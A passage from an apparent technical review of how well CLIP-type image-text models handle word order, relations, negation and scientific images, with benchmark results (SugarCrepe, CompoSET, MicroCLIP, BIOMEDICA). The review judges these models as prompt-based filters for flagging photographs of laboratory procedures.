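| Word order, Flickr photographs | Four kinds of shuffling | 59% | 20% |

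For the word-order tests, the researchers shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, only the other words, whole groups of three words, or the words within each group. A true bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would score no better than guessing on any of the four tests. CLIP did better on all of them, so it uses word order to some extent. But it scored only slightly above guessing on relations, the test most like a laboratory procedure, with 61% for verbs and 56% for positions such as "behind".

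Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled all the words in COCO's captions and had CLIP find the right caption for each picture. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 34% of pictures, compared with 50% before the shuffling. The researchers call such losses marginal, which seems an understatement because CLIP lost a third of its correct answers, though the words alone were enough for the other two thirds.

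They blame the contrastive loss. A training batch almost never contains a second caption with the same words in another order, so CLIP can usually find the right caption from the words alone, without learning who is eating whom.

To test a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included captions with swapped words and pictures similar to the originals. The new model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 86% on COCO word order. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs gave only 63% and 36%, so the gain came from the added captions and pictures.

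### Passing the test without the picture

A model can reject some of the wrong captions in ARO and similar benchmarks, such as "the grass is eating the horse", without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on these benchmarks, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of them beat the best CLIP models.

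This objection weakens the case for NegCLIP more than the case against CLIP. NegCLIP may have raised its score by learning mainly to prefer sensible sentences, but that shortcut doesn't explain CLIP's low score.

For their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible false captions, and people removed any that were true. The researchers then selected questions so that plausibility and grammar no longer gave away the answer. The two text-only models scored 49% to 50%, no better than guessing. On captions with swapped words, NegCLIP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 25.5 points on the older style of test to 4.5 on SugarCrepe. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) similarly reports a larger gain over CLIP on ARO's relations (14.4%) than on SugarCrepe (8.3% on average).

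CLIP itself was still weak on relations between objects. ViT-L/14 chose the true caption 94% of the time when the false one named a different object, but only 65% when it changed the relation and 60% when it swapped two objects. People scored at least 97% on all three. Newer training has mostly helped with objects and attributes. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), SigLIP beats CLIP's ViT-B/32 by 5 to 14 points on those parts of the benchmark, but by only 1.3 points on changed relations, and it does slightly worse on swapped objects.

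*No Hard Negatives Required* explains that a model can pass SugarCrepe by favouring one familiar wording, so SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption in different words and requires the model to rank both above the false one. In both versions, each test compares captions for a single picture, whereas a filter compares many pictures with a fixed prompt.

### One edit to the picture

A benchmark from October 2026 changes both. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, started with 80 generated scenes and had an image model alter one thing at a time, such as a tin's colour or what a person is doing. This gave 1,776 pairs of pictures, each with two captions that differ only in the altered detail. If *s*(*c*, *i*) is the cosine between caption *c* and picture *i*, a model passes when both correct matches outscore both incorrect ones:

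$$\min\big(s(c_1,i_1),\,s(c_2,i_2)\big) > \max\big(s(c_1,i_2),\,s(c_2,i_1)\big)$$

Random scoring would pass 16.7% of the time, because the correct matches take the top two places in 4 of the 24 possible rankings. All 22 models that compare stored embeddings scored below that. The table shows the share of pairs that four of them passed.

| What changes | CLIP ViT-B/32 | MetaCLIP 2 | DFN ViT-H/14 | SigLIP 2 SO400M |
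|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 4.4% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| An object's colour | 20.4% | 27.2% | 35.1% | 36.2% |
| Which object is there | 5.9% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 29.7% |
| A person's action | 7.9% | 31.4% | 33.3% | 48.8% |
| Pose | 3.8% | 4.5% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| State, such as full or empty | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Where an object is | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Whether an object is there | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

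A model can score below chance without consistently matching captions to the wrong pictures. If it gives the same caption a higher score with both pictures, it fails every time, while random scores sometimes pass by luck. On an older test of positions, for instance, CLIP recognised "on" 92% of the time and "under" 22%, because it favoured "on" whatever the picture showed.

The passing rule is also stricter than necessary for a filter, which uses one prompt and only has to rank the two pictures correctly. SigLIP 2 matched both captions to the right pictures in 29.6% of pairs. A single prompt would have picked the right picture at most 65% of the time, assuming the model got one caption right in each of the remaining pairs (0.296 + 0.704/2).

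SigLIP 2 scored highest on actions, which is surprising because this kind of model is supposed to be weak on them. One reason may be that a new action usually brings a new verb, which a model can use even if it ignores word order. Another may be that the image model redrew more of the picture for these edits, changing 21% to 31% of the pixels on average compared with about 8% overall. Either way, a verb such as "pouring" probably belongs in a filter's prompt, at least with a recent model.

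Adding detail to the prompt may help less than expected. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) measures whether a model notices one wrong detail added to a caption. Even a version of CLIP retrained to compare captions more carefully noticed the error only 76.4% of the time.

Generative models can do better on these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of a sample of 200, but Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 13%. Stronger models have come out since. Some of the failures came from the format. Gemini chose the right picture 76.5% of the time when that picture came first and 30% when it came second, so a team using such a model to check CLIP's flags should show it one picture at a time.

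### Why "no" fails

Designers might describe harmless pictures by what is missing from them, as in "a laboratory with no experiment under way". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of wording with two tasks. In the first, the model searches for pictures using descriptions that exclude something, such as a beach without people. In the second, it picks the correct description of a picture from four that differ in what they list as present or absent.

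On the search task with COCO photographs, CLIP's ViT-B/32 put the right picture in its top five 48.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the original captions. The drop is small, probably because the rest of the description still identifies the picture. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) argues that search scores can't reliably show whether a model understands negation.

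Multiple-choice tests show the problem with negation more clearly. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer said that something was present and 3% of the time when it said that something was absent. Guessing would give 25%. The models often chose a sentence that denied an object in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, "this image does not include a dog" scores well because it mentions a dog, while "this image does not include a cat" is true but names nothing in the picture.

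Larger CLIP models did no better, and neither did SigLIP. LLaVA did much better even though it uses a CLIP image encoder, so the main problem is probably how CLIP represents the sentence. *Not Just What's There* (2026) also found that CLIP's text encoder gives a sentence and its negation similar but not identical embeddings.

The prompt about a laboratory with no experiment under way would therefore tend to score high on pictures of experiments. Using it as a contrast prompt would lower the target prompt's relative score on the pictures the filter should catch, which would reduce recall.

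The usual substitute for a negated prompt is a positive description of the harmless picture, such as "clean glassware on a shelf". It works better if it names objects or a setting that the unwanted images don't show. "An empty beaker" is also a positive description, but the scores for full and empty objects suggest that CLIP would hardly distinguish it from "a full beaker".

### Training on negated captions

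Alhamoud and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They took about 10 million web images, used a language model to write captions that mentioned absent objects, and checked the objects with a detector. One training set had ordinary descriptions with an added negated detail, and a second also included multiple-choice questions.

| Fine-tuning data for CLIP | Ordinary search | Negated search | Multiple choice |
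|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original web captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on negated captions raised the score on negated searches by 9.8 points, but fine-tuning on the original captions alone raised it by 6.5. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence that negated captions help, because fine-tuning on the original captions lowered that score. The best version still got almost half the questions wrong. The same language model helped write the training captions and the test questions, so the gain might be smaller on sentences written by people.

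*Bi-MCQ* (2026) still calls negation unresolved. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that models trained to handle denials of things that are present in an image can do worse than plain CLIP on denials of things that are absent, and vice versa. A contrast prompt such as "no experiment" needs both abilities, because it should score low when the image shows an experiment and high when it doesn't. Sammani and colleagues found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation and used it to adjust the model's behaviour without fine-tuning, which may fix the problem with less compute.

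*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 generative models on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that they, too, were substantially less accurate when the question contained a negation. Newer models are probably better at this, but a designer can avoid the problem by asking a question without a negation, such as "Is anyone pouring a liquid?", and treating "no" as the harmless answer.

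### Paired prompts for chest X-rays

Negated prompts can work in a specialised model. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (Tiu et al., 2022) trained a CLIP-type model, CheXzero, on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. To detect a condition, CheXzero compares each X-ray with a pair of prompts, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", and the two cosines are converted into a probability. The average AUC across five conditions was 0.889. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

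Two other medical models did worse in tests by Alhamoud and colleagues. Accuracy on chest X-rays fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH when the models had to choose between having and not having one condition, instead of between two conditions.

The training text probably explains much of the difference. Radiologists routinely write down what they have ruled out, so CheXzero's training data paired "no pleural effusion" with many X-rays that showed none. BioMedCLIP was trained on images from scientific papers, and CONCH on tissue slides. The measures also differ. AUC depends only on how the X-rays rank, so it can be high even if the "no" prompt scores higher than the other prompt on every X-ray. Multiple choice fixes the cutoff at the point where the two prompts score equally. A filter designer can move the cutoff, so AUC is the fairer guide to what a pair of prompts could achieve.

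Hardly anyone captions a photograph of a laboratory bench with "no experiment under way", so a general CLIP model used as a laboratory filter has had little chance to learn which images match such a phrase.

### A flask and a beaker

Suppose the target prompt is "a photo of a person pouring liquid from a flask into a beaker". One photograph shows this, and another shows the same glassware standing unused on the same bench. The photographs differ in several ways, and the evidence is different for each.

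| Difference | Closest finding | Likely effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Person or no person | CLIP ViT-L/14 rejects a wrongly named object 94% of the time | Noticeable |
| Pouring or not pouring | Action edits: CLIP ViT-B/32 passes 7.9%, SigLIP 2 passes 48.8% | Small with old models, larger with new ones |
| Beaker filling or empty | State edits: no model in the detailed results passes more than 3.2% | Almost none |
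| Flask into beaker, or the reverse | CLIP ViT-L/14 is right 60% of the time on swapped objects | Almost none |

The strongest reason to expect similar scores is that the image embeddings hardly change. In CompoSET, a scene and its edited version had an average cosine similarity of 0.986, while two unrelated scenes averaged 0.609. SafeAtlas-VL's cleaning step treated pairs above 0.95 as near-duplicates, so it would probably have deleted one picture from most of CompoSET's edited pairs. Adding or removing a person should change the embedding more than most of CompoSET's edits did.

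If the person accounts for most of the difference in scores, the filter is responding to the person's presence rather than the action, and would also flag somebody standing beside the glassware with a clipboard. A fairer comparison is a person holding the same flask without pouring. Based on these findings, that pair should get nearly equal scores with the original CLIP and modestly different scores with SigLIP 2.

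The prediction is untested because none of these studies compared such photographs. A designer could test it by photographing 100 scenes in all three versions and counting how often the pouring picture scores highest.

Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because a filter applies one cutoff to every scene. Suppose pouring always adds 0.01 to the cosine similarity, while scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.03. A picture of pouring would then always score higher than an otherwise identical picture without pouring, but it would score higher than a non-pouring picture from a different scene only about 59% of the time.

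## Microscope images and photographs of laboratory work

Researchers have filmed a lot of real laboratory work, though not to test filters. Their recordings are relevant because a laboratory filter may have to determine whether a picture shows laboratory work, which technique it shows, and what the technique is for. A filter has to recognise the technique to find pictures of plate streaking, and it may also have to identify the purpose to find pictures of a dangerous procedure, since a school class and a weapons programme can use the same technique.

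We found no published test of whether CLIP or a similar model can separate pictures of dangerous procedures from ordinary laboratory photographs. Unpublished tests may exist, because a developer would have good reason to keep one private. The closest evidence comes from microscope images, figures in research papers and videos of harmless protocols.

### Laboratory or not

CLIP can probably tell a laboratory from most other places, but the evidence is indirect. In *CLIP in medical imaging*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an example of CLIP sorting medical images into broad types, such as chest X-rays, dental X-rays and mammograms, from written prompts alone, though they call such findings preliminary. In *BIOMEDICA*, Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a general CLIP model picked the right kind of microscopy from three options 85.7% of the time.

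Both tasks involve telling apart images that look very different, like the guns and koalas described earlier. A school kitchen, a pharmacy or a dental surgery would be harder to distinguish from a laboratory, but none of these studies included them.

For a better test, a filter designer could use existing laboratory photographs as harmless examples and count how many a CLIP prompt wrongly flags. *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring* (2026) describes two sets of chemistry photographs, Vector-LabPics with 2,187 images and CTG with 1,548. *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds 6,099 labelled vessels of 21 types, and *BEAKER* (2026), a benchmark for robot laboratories, cites a collection covering 25 kinds of apparatus. These collections were built to train robots and detectors to find vessels, not to test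 CLIP prompts.

Text prompts may be unreliable even for identifying glassware. *Shaken, Not Stirred* (2025), a paper on a robot bartender, compared text-prompted detectors with a small detector retrained on pictures of drinking glasses. The retrained detector was more accurate, even when the task was only to find drinking glasses of any kind.

### Matching protocol steps to video clips

The closest thing to a direct test of prompts on laboratory techniques comes from *Egocentric Biochemical Video-and-Language Dataset* (Nishimura, Sakoda and colleagues, 2021). A researcher wore a head-mounted camera during four basic tasks: extracting DNA, copying it by PCR, collecting small rings of DNA from bacteria (a "miniprep"), and making an agarose gel, which is used to sort DNA by size. The 16 videos contained 204 clips, each showing one step of a written protocol.

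The researchers then used the written steps, such as "Centrifuge for 5 minutes", as search queries and ranked all the clips by cosine similarity. They used a different model from CLIP. It was trained to match text with video from HowTo100M, a large collection of narrated how-to videos, and had no further training on laboratory work.

| | Right clip ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 5 | Median rank |
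|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-video model | 2.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 27.0 |
| Random ranking | 1.9% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 28.8 |

The model was right 2.0% of the time, which is no better than chance, partly because some steps look the same, such as adding one primer (a short piece of DNA that starts the copying) and adding another. It apparently couldn't tell the techniques apart either. Judging by the number of steps in each protocol, a model that always chose a clip of the right technique and then guessed the step would have been right about 8% of the time.

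Nishimura and colleagues suggest that HowTo100M doesn't cover biochemistry. When they searched it for the steps in their protocols, the clips they found were unrelated to the queries. Recent CLIP-type models were probably trained on many more laboratory pictures and might do much better. Running them on still frames from the same videos would be an easy way to check.

Training on labelled laboratory video helps a lot. For *ProBio* (Cui, Gong and colleagues, 2023), ten cameras recorded 180.6 hours of researchers carrying out 13 common molecular biology experiments. Cui and colleagues later reported that an improved model, whose code builds on CLIP, recognised the activity with 76.4% accuracy and had the right answer among its top five 99.4% of the time. However, the model had trained on video from the project, in which most of the cameras hung above the benches and instruments of one laboratory.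 It may do worse on web photographs, which could show different benches from any angle.

A caption can also help identify a technique. VentureBeat's *Researchers release Melinda dataset to train AI systems for analyzing study methods* describes a test in which trained models identified the experimental method behind a published figure. Models given both the figure and its caption generally did better than models given only one. The best model was right 66.5% to 90.8% of the time. This task is easier than recognising bench work in a photograph, because a figure's caption often mentions the method.

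### What is in the tube

Even a detector that identified every laboratory technique correctly might not reveal what the technique was being used for. Streaking a harmless bacterium can look identical to streaking a disease-causing one, because a photograph doesn't show which bacterium is on the loop.

Ordinary reagents can be hard to tell apart by sight in laboratory videos. *BioVL-QR* (Nishimoto, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) describes two tubes, labelled GP1 and GP2, that look the same but hold liquids with very different chemical properties. The researchers stuck small QR codes on the equipment and containers and used software to read the names.

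The researchers tested the codes on 23 videos of four basic techniques. A model had to match each step of the protocol to the part of the video that showed it. It assigned 38% of frames correctly on average without the codes, and 43% when the researchers also gave it the names of the objects in the person's hands. The gain is modest, partly because the software could read only 61% of the codes in a sample of frames. The researchers also trained the model on the test videos, though without giving it the answers.

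Cui and colleagues had the same problem. Two of their clips show a person adding a clear liquid to a container, but the liquid is a buffer in one and purified water in the other. They therefore designed a version of their liquid-tracking test that gives the model the protocol as well as the video.

Better prompts can't help a CLIP filter separate school lessons from other uses of the same technique, because the filter compares the prompts only with the image. It could remove every picture of the technique or keep them all. A filter that also uses the caption or the surrounding web page has a better chance, because either may give the purpose.

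A vision-language model could use the caption and picture together, but these models still have difficulty interpreting laboratory evidence. *LabOPBench* (October 2026) contains 756 expert-written questions about what to conclude or do next in an experiment. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. On a subset of 100 questions, the strongest model outscored undergraduates on average, but not people with PhD-level training. Deciding what a photograph is for should usually be easier than answering these questions, so the scores don't estimate how often the checking model would fail, but they are a reason to test it.

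### MicroCLIP and the 160 cell volumes

General CLIP models can be very weak on scientific images that look unlike ordinary photographs. The best measurement of this comes from *MicroCLIP* (Ruan, Wei and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on fluorescence microscopy, in which a dye or marker makes one part of a cell glow against a dark background. It is unrelated to the 2025 paper *microCLIP* mentioned earlier.

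Ruan and colleagues collected about 2.5 million training images from public sources such as the Human Protein Atlas. Each came with two labels, the structure that was glowing and the cell line (a type of cell that laboratories keep growing for research). The training set covers 2,032 combinations of the two. Every image received three captions:

- a short one giving the two labels
- a description of their biology, written by GPT-5.6 Sol
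- a description of the image, written by the open model Qwen3.5 after it was given the picture and its labels

The researchers started MicroCLIP from a small DFN model and kept CLIP's architecture and contrastive loss. During training, they used the short caption half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. They also mixed in about 610,000 general pictures and showed the most common combinations less often so they wouldn't dominate.

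In most of the tests, a model had to choose the right combination of structure and cell line from a list. In the last test, it chose only the structure. That test used 160 three-dimensional images of cells, 32 for each of five structures: actin filaments, endoplasmic reticulum, Golgi apparatus, microtubules and mitochondria. The researchers flattened each image into a two-dimensional picture by keeping the brightest value at every point.

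| Test | Guessing | CLIP | DFN | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | MicroCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images of familiar combinations | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 98.5% |
| New combinations of familiar labels | 1.6% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 67.7% |
| New cell lines | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 7.6% | 34.1% |
| New structure labels | 1.9% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 46.1% |
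| Images from an outside collection | 7.7% | 8.4% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Five structures, 160 volumes | 20% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 88.1% |

OpenAI's CLIP identified 20 of the 160 volumes, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing. A model that gave the same answer every time would also have got 32, so CLIP must have been matching some structures with the wrong names. DFN and SigLIP 2 also scored slightly below guessing, but the difference could be chance. Perception Encoder got 67 right, which suggests that better general training helps even here. These were all small models, and larger versions might do better.

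The comparison between DFN and MicroCLIP is especially useful because MicroCLIP is DFN with additional training. That training raised the score from 28 volumes to 141 without changing the type of image encoder or its 224-pixel input.

But MicroCLIP's accuracy drops from 98.5% to 34.1% on new cell lines and to 36.5% on the outside collection, where images presumably came from other microscopes and were prepared differently. Its lead over Perception Encoder on the outside collection is only 14 points. Training on more images of the same kind didn't help. In a separate comparison, a version trained on a quarter of the microscope images scored 40.9% on the outside collection, and one trained on all of them scored 37.3%.

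Some of these errors may be unavoidable. Ruan and colleagues note that a single fluorescence image may not show which cell line was used, just as a photograph of a tube may not show which reagent it contains. This probably explains part of the gap between the outside collection and the 160 volumes, where naming the structure was enough. The "new" structure labels may also be easier than they seem, because many combine structures the model had already seen separately.

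MicroCLIP also picked the correct image out of 1,000 from its description 63.3% of the time, while no general model exceeded 0.3%. This result overstates how well MicroCLIP handles a user's own words, because Qwen3.5 wrote both the test descriptions and a third of the training captions, and was instructed to name the structure and cell line in the first sentence.

### Training on figures from research papers

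BiomedCLIP and BIOMEDICA cover a much wider range of scientific images. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million figure-caption pairs from 3 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. For BIOMEDICA, Lozano and colleagues extracted 24 million pairs from 6 million papers in the same archive, then continued training a general CLIP model on them to produce BMC-CLIP.

Few of the pictures seem to show anyone doing laboratory work. *BIOMEDICA* reports that about 51% are plots and charts, 12% are diagrams, 10% are microscope images and 8% are clinical images such as scans. The "Tools and Materials" category makes up 1.1%, or 272,399 images, and includes medical equipment and electronic circuits as well as laboratory equipment. The list of image types includes surgical procedures and bacterial cultures but has no entry for a person carrying out a laboratory technique. A follow-up,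 *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (2025), lists similar contents.

Some photographs of procedures could have been counted under other labels. Software sorted the images into 2,000 groups of similar pictures, averaging about 12,000 each, and experts labelled whole groups by what most of the pictures showed. A few hundred photographs of hands at a bench could therefore be in a group labelled as equipment. Some of the 2.9 million diagrams probably illustrate procedures too. Still, the images in the papers mostly show what an experiment found, and the text describes how it was done.

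Lozano and colleagues tested the models on 35 classification tasks without any task-specific training. The last column shows results for their best version of BMC-CLIP, which they trained on 6 million pairs after removing plots, tables and other figures unlike the test images.

| Task | General CLIP | BiomedCLIP | BMC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 20.4% | 36.0% | 65.8% |
| Retina photographs | 23.8% | 26.1% | 43.6% |
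| Tissue slides, mostly of tumours | 43.9% | 48.8% | 55.8% |
| Cell structures and organisms | 44.8% | 49.1% | 53.5% |
| Blood cells and smear tests | 20.2% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.9% | 56.0% | 56.7% |
| Images from keyhole surgery | 67.5% | 53.4% | 55.3% |
| Average of all ten groups of tasks | 41.1% | 41.2% | 47.7% |

On average, BiomedCLIP was no better than the larger general model. It did better on skin lesions and tissue slides but worse on X-rays and surgery. It was clearly better at finding pictures from captions. On about 7,000 biomedical pictures from Flickr, it ranked the right picture in the top 100 for 35.6% of captions, compared with 24.6% for general CLIP.

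BMC-CLIP gained 6.6 points on average, but most of that came from the skin lesion test. Without it, the gain falls to about 2.3 points. The version trained on all 24 million pairs averaged only 41.4%, so the choice of training images mattered more than their number. Half of those pairs were plots and charts, which would help little with recognising tissue or skin.

The surgery result is the most relevant to photographs of procedures. The images come from a camera inside the patient, and the model has to judge whether a particular organ is visible, so guessing scores 50%. General CLIP scored 67.5%, and both specialised models lost most of that advantage over guessing. Training on figures from papers apparently made them worse at images that papers rarely contain. Averaging the weights of the general model and the full-data version of BMC-CLIP brought the surgery score back to 67.7%, but the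 mean score across all tasks was then only 42.1%.

### Would a specialised encoder repair the filter?

MicroCLIP shows that inexpensive specialised training can get useful results from prompts that had failed completely. The training took 55 hours on eight GPUs, or about $900 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Its 67.7% on new combinations is also encouraging, because an encoder trained on harmless techniques might recognise a dangerous procedure described as a new combination of familiar equipment and actions. Nobody would then need to collect pictures of the procedure.

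The captions would be much harder to get than the computing time. MicroCLIP could use labels because the people who made the images had recorded which structure and cell line they showed. Other specialised models rely on similar records. The datasets that Zhao and colleagues list take most of their text from medical reports and research papers, and some from textbooks and social media. Photographs of bench work rarely come with similar records or text.

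Videos could fill part of the gap. *FineBio* (Yagi, Ohashi and colleagues, 2024) contains 14.5 hours of video of 32 people performing mock biology experiments, with labels for the protocol, its steps and the individual hand movements. *SciVideoBench* (2025) draws its questions from videos of research-level experiments, some of which may have narration or a written protocol that could serve as captions. But the videos still cover a small range of techniques. ProBio has 13 experiments, while MicroCLIP was trained on more than 2,000 combinations of labels.

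Using a general model to write the missing captions may not work either. Ruan and colleagues tested GPT-6 on 60 images, with ten structure and cell line combinations to choose from for each. It got 22 right, compared with 57 for MicroCLIP. In one example, its description of the cells' appearance was good, but it gave the wrong structure and cell line. GPT-6 would probably do better on bench photographs, which look more like ordinary pictures, but an expert would have to check the technique names.

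Recognising a cell structure is also a different problem from recognising a procedure. In MicroCLIP's images, the marked structure glows and almost everything else is dark, so the model can learn its texture and shape. A photograph of plate streaking has hands, a loop, a dish and a cluttered background, and the model has to recognise what the hand is doing with the loop. CLIP's weakness at recognising relations between objects could persist even after training on millions of such photographs, because the contrastive loss would be the same.

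Web photographs would be a hard test for a specialised encoder, because nearly all of them come from laboratories that were not in its training data. If its accuracy fell as far as MicroCLIP's did on the outside collection, it would miss many of the target images. A designer would have to hold out whole laboratories for testing, because held-out frames from the training videos would give a misleadingly high score, like MicroCLIP's 98.5%.

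A team with enough labelled pictures to train the encoder could also train an ordinary classifier. On familiar combinations, a classifier trained on the same microscope images scored 97.7%, almost as high as MicroCLIP. The specialised encoder is therefore worth training mainly for procedures that have no labelled pictures, where its accuracy is lower and harder to check.
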